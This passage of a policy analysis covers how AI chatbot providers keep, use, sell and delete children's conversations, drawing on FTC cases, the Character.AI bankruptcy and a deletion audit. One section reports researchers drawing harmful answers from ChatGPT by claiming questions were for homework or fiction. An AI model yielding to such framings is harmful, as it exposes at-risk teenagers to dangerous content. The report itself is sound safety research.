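Edmodo ran an online platform where teachers held virtual classes, shared materials and set work. According to the FTC's complaint of 22 May 2023, the company had no retention policy until 2020 and kept students' information indefinitely. It held data from about 36 million student accounts, of which about one million were active. Edmodo then adopted a policy of deleting data after two years.

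Edmodo relied mainly on schools to authorise data collection on parents' behalf, but the FTC alleged that it hadn't given schools the information they needed to do so, and that it had used children's data for advertising. Even valid authorisation would have been a weak reason to keep about 35 million inactive accounts, because schools authorise data collection for teaching, and the teaching had ended.

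The order set a $6 million penalty, which the court suspended because Edmodo could not pay. The company had already stopped operating in the United States. The deletion terms covered data that Edmodo had collected without proper consent and models built from it. If Edmodo resumed business, it would need a retention schedule listing what information it collects, how it uses that information and when it will delete it. Most companies can avoid Amazon's mistake by tracing copies. Edmodo made the simpler mistake of going years without setting a deletion date.

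In June 2023, Microsoft agreed to pay $20 million over children's accounts on its Xbox gaming service. The FTC alleged that from 2015 to 2020 Microsoft kept information about children who had started to create an account, sometimes for years, even when a parent never completed the process. Microsoft blamed a technical fault and said its policy was to keep such data for only 14 days. The order requires Microsoft to delete the data within two weeks if a parent doesn't consent. Likewise, a company whose assistant asks a parent to approve memory has to delete what it collected for the request if the parent never answers.

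In December 2025, the FTC announced a case over a data breach at Illuminate Education, which sells software that schools use to track pupils' progress. A hacker had reached the data of about 10 million pupils, including some health information, with the login of an employee who had left more than three years earlier. The FTC's proposed order required the company to delete data it didn't need and to publish and follow a retention schedule. The agency brought the case under its general power over unfair and deceptive practices, which also protects teenagers aged 13 and over, whereas COPPA's ban on indefinite retention covers only children under 13.

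### Why a safety record is harder to limit

The case for remembering warning signs is strong. A child might describe hopelessness on Monday and ask about a medicine's dose on Thursday, and the question would seem ordinary on its own. OpenAI also says that some risks become clear only from a pattern across conversations. In its internal tests, safety summaries improved safe responses across conversations by 52% in cases of harm to others, a larger gain than in suicide and self-harm cases. Users comparing everyday answers with and without the summaries had no meaningful preference, so the extra context didn't seem to make ordinary chats worse.

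These tests used conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. The results support keeping some record for some time, but they don't show how long a record stays useful or how often it misleads the assistant about a real child.

The case against keeping a safety record is that it gathers a child's worst moments in one place. A thief or a lawyer would have to search through months of maths conversations in an ordinary log to find a panic attack, but could find it easily in a set of safety summaries. If someone leaks the summaries, or one parent obtains them in a custody dispute, every entry identifies a child whom software linked to suicide, self-harm or violence. Some entries will be wrong, and children can't correct them without access to the record.

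ChatGPT uses the summaries only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI does not intend them for personalisation. Mental health experts advised the company on how long ChatGPT should take earlier warning signs into account. OpenAI therefore has some basis for choosing a period, but publicly describes it only as "a limited time". A regulator should ask for the number of days and the advice behind it.

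Other providers have published how long they keep related records. In 2025, Anthropic's policy allowed it to keep chats that its systems had flagged as breaking its usage rules for up to two years, and the scores those systems assigned for up to seven years. Google could keep Gemini chats for up to three years if human reviewers had read them, even after the user deleted them. These periods show that "a limited time" could mean several years. But the companies keep this data to enforce rules and check quality, so the records aren't directly equivalent to safety summaries, and an assessor would need the current policies.

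American crisis rules for companion chatbots don't require companies to keep long records of conversations. California's SB 243, as enacted in 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many referrals they made, without identifying any user. New York's earlier companion law requires a protocol for detecting suicidal statements and referring the user to help. A company can detect these statements and refer the user during the conversation, then keep only a count of referrals.

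A defensible safety record would contain only the date, the type of danger, one factual sentence and an expiry date. The company would store it separately from saved memories, bar its use for advertising, training and personalisation, and keep it past its expiry date only after a new sign of danger. The company would tell every child in advance that such records exist. The 30 days in the schedule are a starting point for discussion with clinicians. New York's new law, which has no safety exception, appears to bar providers from using even this record with minors in later sessions.

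### How well parental alerts work

Providers may also argue that they need safety records to warn parents. For ChatGPT's linked accounts, software checks for signs that a teenager may be considering self-harm, and a small team of trained reviewers examines what it finds. If the reviewers see acute distress, they contact the parent by email, text message and push notification, unless the parent has opted out. OpenAI promises to share only the information the parent needs to protect the teenager. In August 2026, it added alerts about eating disorders.

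Tests suggest that a parent can't rely on these alerts. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert arrived. Fowler's *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe* (2026) reports that some of the conversations lasted up to an hour. The testers received four alerts in their broader testing, all on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives a lower count for a smaller set of prompts. Calculating a detection rate from either count would require knowing how many conversations deserved an alert.

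The Institute inferred that alerts depend more on accumulated history than on the severity of what a teenager types. OpenAI disagreed, telling the Associated Press that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). Fowler acknowledges that activation can take several hours but describes failures well after that. The Institute belongs to Common Sense Media, which receives funding from OpenAI.

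A second test helps to separate the two explanations. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a research and advocacy group formerly called the Center for Countering Digital Hate, published *Safety Not Found* on 23 November 2026. Its researchers created four ChatGPT accounts for simulated 13-year-olds, in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada. They linked each account to a parent account and waited at least a day before testing. From 13 to 16 October, they asked ChatGPT the same 30 questions from each account, ten each on eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm.

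Brinsa reports that the British and Irish parents received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents received none, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days after the test. The Irish parent later received a second warning, that ChatGPT would temporarily pause the teenager's account. No parent received a warning about eating disorders. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports the Center's conclusion that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. The Center presumably counted conversations rather than parents, since half of the parents did get a warning.

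The two quick warnings came on accounts with little history, so alerts don't always require weeks of sensitive chats. The accounts in the other two countries received no warning after the same wait, so slow activation is a poor explanation there. With only one account per country, the test can't show that alerts work better in Europe. The reviewers' workload may be a factor. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material it has to read.

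The Center's researchers also judged 49 of ChatGPT's 120 first answers harmful. After they pressed further on the remaining questions, often by saying they were for homework or fiction, the total rose to 98. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that the Center does not apply its method consistently across AI products. The figures don't measure how often an ordinary teenager gets a harmful answer. The researchers opened a new conversation for every question, so ChatGPT could detect the pattern only by carrying information between chats. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it had no safety summary for these accounts or had one that didn't prevent many of the harmful answers.

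Many of the missed alerts had nothing to do with memory. One of the Institute's testers wrote about making a plan to end her life, and a reviewer could understand that without reading earlier chats. Keeping more history would not fix such failures, so a provider can't use them to justify keeping safety records longer. A regulator should ask how many conversations the software flags, how many of those a person reviews, and how much time passes between the message and the alert. It should also ask how long the company keeps flags that reviewers dismissed, because each is a record of a child who was probably not in danger.

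### When a court suspends deletion

A lawsuit can interrupt even a well-run deletion schedule. A company that expects litigation must preserve relevant evidence, and a legal hold is an instruction to suspend deletion for that purpose. The best-known chatbot example comes from the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI.

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The publishers believed that deleted chats might contain evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. The order applied even when a user had requested the deletion or privacy law required it. It covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, along with business customers who connected to OpenAI's models without an agreement that nothing would be stored. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise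 or the version for universities.

OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy promises, but District Judge Sidney Stein let it stand. OpenAI kept the preserved chats in a separate system and limited access to a small legal and security team.

If a 14-year-old with a free account had deleted a chat about a panic attack in June 2025, it would have disappeared from the screen, but OpenAI would have had to keep the text past the usual 30 days. OpenAI would also have had to keep a temporary chat, because automatic deletion was suspended for those too.

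The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Judge Wang approved on 9 October. OpenAI could return to its normal deletion periods from that September date, except for certain accounts that the publishers had identified. Data already preserved was not erased when the order ended, and OpenAI said it would continue to store a limited set of user data from April to September 2025. Chats that users had never deleted also became evidence. In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats after removing identifying details, and Judge Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

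Legal holds can also serve children. Families who sue over a teenager's death need the conversation log, and a company that deleted it after learning of the claim would destroy their best evidence. Such a hold can be limited to one account, whereas the order against OpenAI covered hundreds of millions of people because the publishers couldn't know in advance which chats mattered.

A provider cannot guarantee deletion by a fixed date, because a court may order it to keep records. It can promise a normal deletion period and explain this exception. During a legal hold, the company should move the affected records to where the assistant cannot access them, tell users which accounts and dates the hold covers, and record the day it ends. The original deadlines have usually passed by then, so the schedule needs a new one, such as 30 days after the hold ends. An auditor examining ChatGPT should ask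 whether OpenAI still holds the chats it preserved between April and September 2025, how many belong to minors, and when it will delete them.

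## Keeping children's conversations out of training, advertising and company sales

A provider that keeps the 14-year-old's chats for 90 days so that the child can reread them could also train a model on them, use them to choose advertisements, or sell them with the business. A retention schedule doesn't prevent this, because it limits how long the company keeps the chats, not how it uses them. Deleting the originals on time doesn't undo training that has already happened or erase copies that another company holds.

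### Which permission each use needs

The child's message about simultaneous equations, dyslexia and the panic attack can end up in training data, advertising and a company sale without the child doing anything more. The provider stores the message in a conversation log so that it can display the chat. Engineers can copy a batch of logs into a training dataset, perhaps after removing names, and an advertising system can read the topic from the same log. If the company later sells its app, the buyer receives the log with the rest of the database.

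The permission each move needs depends on the child's age and country.

| New use | Child under 13, United States | 14-year-old, United States | 14-year-old, European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the provider's own model | Notice to the parent and the parent's general consent | No federal consent rule, but the company must keep its promises | A lawful basis and a compatible purpose; explicit consent for health data |
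| Training another company's model | Separate parental consent | The same, plus some state limits on sharing | The same, and the other company needs its own lawful basis |
| Choosing advertisements | Parental consent, and separate consent if another company receives the data | The company's promises and some state limits | Normally consent; online platforms may not use profiling to advertise to minors |
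| Selling the business with its chats | Parental consent before another company receives the data | The privacy policy, state law and, in bankruptcy, the court | The buyer needs its own lawful basis; explicit consent for health data |

The protections in the third column are the weakest. In much of the United States, a 14-year-old's main protection is the company's own privacy policy.

### What developers' privacy policies allowed

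The most detailed comparison of those policies is *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University study of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The researchers hand-coded 28 documents that applied to the six companies' consumer chatbots in May 2025, using a list of practices drawn mainly from California's privacy law. A second team member reviewed the coding. OpenAI's rules were spread across six documents, because companies often described training in help pages rather than in the main policy.

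All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. Anthropic began doing so in September 2025, when it switched from an opt-in to an opt-out system. Amazon's written policies didn't mention AI training, so the evidence for it is weaker and comes from a notice inside its Nova chatbot.

The study's table lists Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely. According to its text, however, every company appeared to keep some chat data indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks. Anthropic kept chats for 30 days if the user had opted out of training, and for five years otherwise.

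King and colleagues conclude that four of the six companies appeared to train on children's chats, but this finding is partly an inference.

- **Google** trained on chats from users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in.
- **Meta and OpenAI** accepted users from 13 and described no separate treatment for them, so the researchers inferred that both trained on teenagers' chats by default.
- **Amazon** is the least certain of the four. The text says it accepted users from 13, while the table says it didn't allow teenage accounts.
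- **Microsoft** collected minors' data but excluded signed-in users under 18 from training.
- **Anthropic** didn't accept minors. It also didn't verify ages, so a 14-year-old who claimed to be an adult would now be in the training data by default.

The inference about OpenAI was still correct in April 2026, when training was on by default for teenagers. The other companies may have changed their rules since the study, so an assessor should check the current versions.

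The study also found that companies usually excluded business customers' chats from training. A child's chats with a school's licensed assistant may therefore be excluded, while chats about the same homework on a personal account may be used.

Google and OpenAI both disclosed that people might also review chats for training. Only Microsoft described removing specific details such as names and phone numbers before training. Removing those details wouldn't reliably hide the 14-year-old's identity, because a chat that mentions the school, the parents' separation and football practice on certain evenings could identify the child to anyone who knows the family.

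### Advertising in assistants

An assistant can choose an advertisement based on the current question, on earlier chats and memories, or on a profile shared with another of the company's services. The last two methods give the company a commercial reason to keep more data about each user.

ChatGPT shows no ads on accounts that OpenAI treats as under 18. OpenAI began testing ads on adult accounts in the United States in February 2026, and said it matched them to the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's earlier responses to ads. It promised not to share chats with advertisers and to keep ads away from subjects such as health and mental health. A 14-year-old who registered as 19 and uses a free account could still see an ad chosen partly on the basis of months of conversation.

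Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use conversations with Meta AI to personalise content and advertisements on its other services, except in the EU, Britain and South Korea. It excluded sensitive topics, including health, religion and sexual orientation, but this depends on software recognising them. "Had a panic attack" is easy to recognise, but "can't face school tomorrow" could be mistaken for an ordinary remark about school. Meta had earlier limited advertisers to age and location when targeting teenagers, which should keep a teenager's chats out of advertising if the account is correctly classified as a teenager's.

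A ban on showing advertisements to minors also does not cover the use of their childhood data once they turn 18. ChatGPT's teen protections end at 18, but older memories may remain. Unless the advertising system ignores messages written before that birthday, what a user typed at 14 could influence the advertisements they see at 18. A regulator should therefore ask whether the company permanently excludes minors' data from advertising.

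### Two proposed bans

The Youth AI Privacy Act, whose session limits would restrict memory, would also ban advertising to minors, training on their personal data and profiling them, according to Senator Markey's summary of the original bill.

The *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, protects adults as well as children. The comparison below uses Foushee's text of 9 July and Markey's original bill, which the Senate committee later replaced with a substitute.

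| Question | Youth AI Privacy Act, as introduced | People-First Chatbot Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| May the chatbot show advertisements? | Not to minors | Yes, but the company may not use anyone's chat log to choose or customise them |
| May the company train on chats? | Not on minors' personal data | Not on minors' data; on adults' data only with consent |
| May it sell chats? | No separate rule, but it may use minors' inputs only for answers and safety | No, whatever the user's age |
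| May it profile users? | Not minors | Only as far as a user's express request requires |
| Could users sue? | Yes, until the committee removed that right | Yes, for up to $10,000 per violation of the data rules, or more if their losses are greater |

The advertising rules complement each other. Markey's ban is easier to check, because any advertisement on a known minor's account would be a violation. But the ban works only if the company knows the user's age. Foushee's rule would protect a 14-year-old on an adult account, but an auditor would have to trace how the system chose each advertisement.

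Foushee's training ban applies even if a parent agrees. It exempts testing a model for risks of harm to users and making changes that reduce those risks. The exception seems reasonable, though a company could stretch it by calling ordinary improvements safety work.

Two provisions need redrafting. One prohibits processing a minor's chat log without a parent's consent, which the text defines to include using and storing it. Read literally, this would stop an assistant from answering a 17-year-old's maths question until a parent agreed. The other lets a company keep chat logs for five years, which is far too long for a child's homework chats.

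The ban on selling chat logs has no exception for mergers or bankruptcies. It would apply if a company sold its database, but it might not apply to a sale of the company's shares, because the same company would still hold the chats under a new owner.

### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind the role-play app Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell or license all or nearly all its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It had stopped minors from having open-ended chats the year before but had kept their old ones, so it still had those chats when it needed money for its creditors.

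The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reports that the company held chats from more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered as minors' accounts. The records linked each chat to a profile, an IP address and other metadata, and included risk scores for users the company had flagged. Some users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts with characters posing as therapists and doctors.

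#### What the privacy policy promised

Federal bankruptcy law protects customers' data mainly through the company's own privacy policy. If the policy in force when the company files for bankruptcy prohibits passing personal information to outside companies, a sale must either be consistent with that policy or go through a review. A consumer privacy ombudsman then advises the court, which must consider whether the sale would break other laws. A company whose policy already permits such transfers can argue that it doesn't need the review.

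Character.AI's policy told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company argued this policy allowed it to transfer users' chats to the buyer. A 14-year-old or a parent would reasonably have understood the promise to rule out selling the chats for cash as part of the business, even though lawyers distinguish between selling data by itself and passing it to a service's new owner.

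The U.S. Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, called the policy "ambiguous" and wanted an ombudsman. Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) reports that the Trustee also asked for a record of the policy's earlier versions and of how the company had told users about changes. The record matters because the company may have made different promises to users who joined under different versions.

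At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but didn't require one. The court later ordered the appointment, and the Trustee named Lucy L. Thomson on 18 November, according to the list of filings in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026). The ombudsman can advise the judge but can't block the sale. Thomson had less than three weeks before the sale hearing to review records from 21 million accounts and the models built with users' chats.

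#### What the buyer agreed to

On 14 November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as the opening bidder for the app, at $10 million plus some liabilities. The company asked to keep the bidder's backer confidential, arguing that disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the judge approved the opening bid on condition that the company name the backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors.

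The sale contract signed on 16 November required a court order allowing the chats to be transferred "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that the contract contained statements by Character.AI about users' consent, age checks and minors, but that these lapsed once the sale closed. The buyer made no privacy or safety commitments in the contract for after the sale.

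A coalition of attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject the proposed sale terms, arguing that the buyer could ignore deletion requests and resell the data. They wanted any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data. Their filing, quoted in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026), also covers chats that adult users wrote as minors.

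#### Which data would transfer

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid that Character.ai valued at more than $32 million in its 2 December announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately won a licence to some of Character.ai's technology for $20 million.

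The company denied that this was a sale of user data to a data buyer. It said user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It also said Smirks and Pangs would not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any data associated with them. The company said the buyer is committed to maintaining its safety and privacy standards.

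| Data or asset | Would it transfer under the announced terms? |
|---|---|
| Adult users' accounts, characters and chat histories | Yes |
| Adult users' IP addresses, other metadata and risk scores | Probably; the states list them as part of the sale, and the company refers only to "user information" |
| Accounts of users under 18 and associated data | No |
| Chats that a user now over 18 wrote as a minor | The company has not announced an exclusion |
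| Chats of minors who registered as adults | Probably, unless the company has identified them as minors |
| AI models | Yes, with no announced exception for models trained on minors' chats |

Excluding minors' accounts is a large improvement on the terms the states objected to. Many adult users want to keep characters and stories they have spent years on, which is a fair reason to transfer their accounts. But Character.AI has been open to the public since 2022, so someone who confided in a character at 15 may now be 18 or older. If the company sorts accounts by users' current age, it would hand over that person's childhood chats. The court could prevent this by requiring the company to sort chats by how old the user was when writing them.

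The announcement also doesn't explain what will happen to the minors' data that stays with the seller. The seller would no longer have an app that needs the chats, though lawsuits and investigations may require it to preserve some of them. The court order should name who will hold those chats, prohibit any other use and set a date for deletion. It should also apply the same exclusion to Immersive Holdings, a second bidder that could acquire the platform if the first deal fails.

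The court has not yet ruled on the sale. It planned to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to close them around 31 December. The final order can differ from the contract and the announcement, so anyone citing the case should check it.

The 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe offers a partial precedent. The company had about 13 million customers, according to a filing of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri. The ombudsman in the case recommended asking customers to opt in to the transfer of their data, according to a case summary by Midpage (2025), a legal research service. But 23andMe's privacy statement had long disclosed that customers' data could be transferred in a sale, and the judge approved a $305 million deal with a non-profit founded by the company's co-founder. The non-profit agreed to keep the existing privacy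 policy. Smirks and Pangs made no such commitment in its November contract.

### Why deleting a chat doesn't change a trained model

Even if every minor's chat stayed behind, the models could carry some of their influence to the buyer. During training, a program has the model predict the next piece of text in an example, measures the error, and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce it. The basic step is:

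new parameter = old parameter − step size × gradient

The gradient measures how the error would change if a parameter changed, and training uses it to adjust the parameters. If a batch of examples includes the child's message, that message contributes to the gradient. Every later adjustment starts from the resulting parameters, so the company can't simply subtract the child's contribution afterwards. Deleting the chat from the database doesn't reverse any of these adjustments.

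A single message usually has a tiny effect on a model trained on it. But models can memorise distinctive or repeated text, and Jones notes that people can sometimes recover personal information from them, a risk that European data protection authorities have warned about. A model may still contain a name even if a filter stops it from repeating that name. The chats of millions of minors could also have a large combined effect, such as teaching a model which replies keep teenagers talking. The company would benefit from that even if nobody could recover a single sentence from the chats.

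The only sure way to remove the influence of children's conversations from a model is to retrain it from a point before those conversations were used. Faster methods, known as machine unlearning, adjust an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples, but it is hard to verify that they have removed all of the influence. A company can make removal cheaper by using minors' data only in a separate final stage of training, though it is better not to train on that data at all.

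### What model destruction orders have covered

The FTC has responded to this problem with model destruction orders. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled FTC allegations that their weight-loss app for children had collected information from users under 13 without proper parental consent. The order required the companies to destroy specified children's data and any models or algorithms built with personal information the Kurbo programme had collected from children under 13. They also paid a $1.5 million penalty.

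The FTC's 2021 order against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, covered adults as well as children. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and had kept photos after promising to delete them when users deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to destroy the models and algorithms it had developed with biometric information from the app. Because the case rested on broken promises and not on COPPA, the same approach could protect teenagers who are too old for COPPA, such as a 14-year-old.

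Both orders came from settlements, so no court ruled in either case on whether the FTC could impose that remedy on a company that objected. Both also concerned products much narrower than a large language model. A general-purpose model learns from vast amounts of text, and children's chats may be a very small part of it. Destroying the whole model would affect every other user and could cost the company far more than it profited from the violation. King and colleagues note that by 2025 the FTC had not taken such action against a large language model developer over privacy.

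An order could still apply to part of a language model. Developers usually train a base model first and then adjust it with selected conversations. If the company used minors' chats only in the second stage, it could destroy the adjusted versions and return to the base model. If it used them in the first, it would have to retrain the base model or justify an alternative. The order should also cover smaller models trained on the affected model's answers and copies held by licensees. Otherwise, the company could keep most of the benefit of using the chats.

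Character.AI is a stronger candidate for this remedy than most providers. It states in its documentation that it trains on users' interactions, and Kentucky's attorney general has alleged that it used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model. Jones reports that the company told its proposed buyer it had records of where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents applied. The court could use those records to identify the models it needs to exclude.

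The attorneys general asked the court to exclude models trained on specified sensitive data from the sale, citing the FTC's orders. Excluding them could make the app worth much less, which would hurt creditors and adults who want the service to continue. The court could instead require the company to produce its training records first, then allow the transfer of only those model versions that the company can show don't depend on minors' chats.

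### Conditions to set before a company fails

A regulator has more influence when it approves a product, settles a case or reviews an impact assessment than after the company goes bankrupt, when creditors want a quick sale and the engineers may have left. At any of those earlier points, it can set three conditions on how the company handles minors' conversations.

The company stores minors' chats, memories and safety records separately from adults' data, and its training and advertising systems have no access to the minors' records. Each record is labeled with the user's age group at the time it was written, and the label stays the same when the user turns 18. If the company later discovers that an adult account belongs to a 14-year-old, it also moves the account's old records to the minors' storage and checks whether any have entered a training dataset. It also keeps a list of the datasets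 used for each model version.

**Transfers should require fresh consent.** Before a minor's conversations go to a new owner, the company should name the buyer, explain what the buyer will do with them, and get consent. Agreement to the original terms of service shouldn't count, and the company should delete the chats if nobody answers. For a child under 13, the parent should have to consent. Where the law requires a parent's consent for a 14-year-old, the teenager should have to agree as well, because the chats may describe that parent. The rule should cover sales of shares as well as assets, because a company can move its assets into a new subsidiary and then sell the subsidiary, as 23andMe did.

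**Deletion on insolvency.** A company that stops operating should delete minors' conversations after a short download period. In the United States, bankruptcy law can override a term that takes away a company's property only because it has become insolvent. A safer term would require deletion whenever the company closes its service to minors or proposes to transfer their data, whether or not it is bankrupt. Under such a term, Character.AI would have had to delete most of the minors' chats after it closed open-ended chat to them in November 2025, about a year before the auction.

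While it is still solvent, the company should set aside money for deleting children's chats, perhaps with an outside administrator, because staff and cloud storage cost money even after the business closes. The administrator can keep any chats that are under a legal hold in a sealed archive until the case ends.

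## Checking what is stored and whether deletion works

All the deletion duties described so far depend on companies' delete controls working. If the 14-year-old deletes the note about the panic attack and the chat it came from, both disappear from the screen, but the child can't tell whether the assistant still has the information.

The broadest public test of these controls is FORGETMENOT, an audit that Jarin and colleagues published in November 2026. They gave invented facts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, checked what each assistant kept, deleted everything they could and asked again. An authority could adapt the method to minors' accounts but would need to fix several weaknesses first.

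### How the audit worked

Jarin and colleagues invented two people and gave each 83 attributes, such as a diet, a home address, a medical condition and a history of drug use. They opened free accounts and left nearly all settings at their defaults. In one test, the user mentioned these facts in ordinary conversations while asking for help, but never asked the assistant to remember anything. In the other, the user asked for help with pasted text, such as an email, that contained the facts along with words such as "remember".

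The researchers tested each assistant with all memory on, then with the chats deleted but saved memory kept, and finally with both deleted. They waited 48 hours after deletion. At each stage they looked at the memory page, asked what the assistant remembered about the user, and asked about each attribute by name. They also made indirect requests, such as a task the assistant could complete only by using the fact. The audit took about 3,800 sessions in June and July 2026. They used GPT-4.1 to compare the answers with the invented facts.

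### What the assistants kept

The table shows what percentage of the 83 attributes the researchers found after they deleted the chats but kept saved memory. The first three columns of figures cover ordinary conversation. Replika's totals are calculated from the published averages.

| Assistant | Shown on the memory page | Revealed by specific questions | Total stored | Total stored after pasted text |
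|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% | 80.7% | 84.3% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% | 59.0% | 47.0% |
| Copilot | 0% | 34.9% | 39.8% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30.1% | 33.7% | 44.6% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% | 31.3% | 47.0% |
| Average | 20.7% | 41.9% | 48.9% | 57.6% |

On average, specific questions revealed 21 percentage points more of the facts than the memory page did. Gemini and Copilot account for much of this gap because neither showed any of the facts on a memory page. For Claude, the memory page and the specific questions each revealed 21 facts, but the total across methods was 26, so no single method found them all.

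OpenAI tells users that they can ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them. In the audit, ChatGPT gave 26 facts in response to that general question and 59 in response to specific questions. A parent who asked only the general question would learn less than half of what ChatGPT could produce.

Every assistant except Replika stored more when pasted text contained words such as "remember". A child could trigger this by accident, for example by pasting a teacher's message that begins "Remember to bring".

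Stored facts can also reach other people. Jarin and colleagues had Gemini send emails with all memory on, and 59 of the 83 facts appeared in at least one email although the current chat didn't contain them. If the 14-year-old asked an assistant to email a teacher about late homework, the message might mention the panic attack. The researchers used prompts meant to draw the facts out, so the test doesn't show how often this would happen in normal use.

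### What remained after deletion

The next table shows how often answers to specific questions contained the correct fact. "Before" means saved memory was still in place, and "after" means the researchers had deleted both chats and saved memory. The last column averages the results for specific questions and indirect requests across both kinds of account.

| Assistant | Ordinary conversation, before and after | Pasted text, before and after | Average after deletion |
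|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% → 26.7% | 45.5% → 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Replika | about 26% → 13.4% | about 21% → 17.8% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 24.8% → 23.8% | 33.3% → 1.9% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 10.3% → 0.0% | 21.4% → 7.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 10.1% → 0.6% | 19.4% → 5.0% | 2.1% |

More than a quarter of ChatGPT's answers to specific questions still contained the deleted fact, a higher rate than the average suggests. These facts included a bowel disease, an estrangement from parents and experiences of harassment. After ordinary conversation, Replika revealed mental health information in about 69% of its answers on that subject, which is worrying in an app that people use for companionship.

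Copilot's results are the strangest. Deleting saved memory made almost no difference after ordinary conversation but removed nearly everything after pasted text, and there is no obvious reason why pasted text would be easier to delete. Each test used only two invented people, so a failed deletion on one account could have changed the result a great deal. Copilot's average of 10.4% is therefore a poor guide to what a typical user would experience.

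### How far to trust the figures

An assistant can get a fact right by guessing. To limit this, Jarin and colleagues chose rare values and unusual combinations, such as a young adult with a rare chronic illness, and used an older language model to check that the values were hard to predict. They also labelled confident wrong answers separately. These precautions work well for a fact such as the approval of a US work visa, which ChatGPT revealed after deletion, but less well for relationship status or alcohol use, which have only a few likely answers. The researchers describe no control account that had never received the facts, so the number of lucky guesses is unknown.

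The AI judge matched human labels on 99% of a sample of 500 answers, which is accurate enough to support ChatGPT's 26.7% leak rate. But a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of answers would report a higher rate than Claude's 0.6% even if deletion had worked perfectly. The evidence that all five assistants leaked facts after deletion is therefore weak for Claude after ordinary conversation, although its 5% rate after pasted text is harder to dismiss.

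The 48-hour wait was also shorter than the time companies allow themselves for deletion, so some of the facts may have disappeared later. OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* both allow 30 days. Google generally needs about two months, and backups can last up to six months. Gemini had no working option to delete all memories, so the researchers repeated the chat deletion. After ordinary conversation, its leakage then fell to zero on specific questions and 2.9% on indirect requests, possibly because the first deletion had needed more time.

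But these periods are for erasing stored copies. OpenAI's help article on memory says that deleting a saved memory stops it from being used for future personalisation, though updates can take time to spread. A child who deletes a note on Monday can reasonably expect the assistant to stop using it by Wednesday.

The researchers may also have missed a copy in ChatGPT. They deleted the chats and the list of saved memories, but accounts with OpenAI's rebuilt memory can also have a memory summary, which users may need to clear separately. OpenAI had announced in June that the rebuilt memory would reach free users within weeks, so the researchers' accounts may have had it. If the summary explains part of the leakage, the delete buttons worked but didn't cover everything, and a 14-year-old would be even more likely than the researchers to miss the summary.

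None of the accounts in the audit represented a minor. The invented people had credit scores and jobs, and OpenAI launched its teen mode only after the audit. Gemini's results may not apply to teenagers, because Google does not let users under 18 save information, at least "for now", according to its page *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. None of the five companies appears to have replied publicly to the audit.

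Despite these limits, the audit is good evidence that ChatGPT and Replika could still produce some deleted facts two days later. It isn't precise enough to rank the five assistants or show what happens on a child's account.

### A test procedure for minors' accounts

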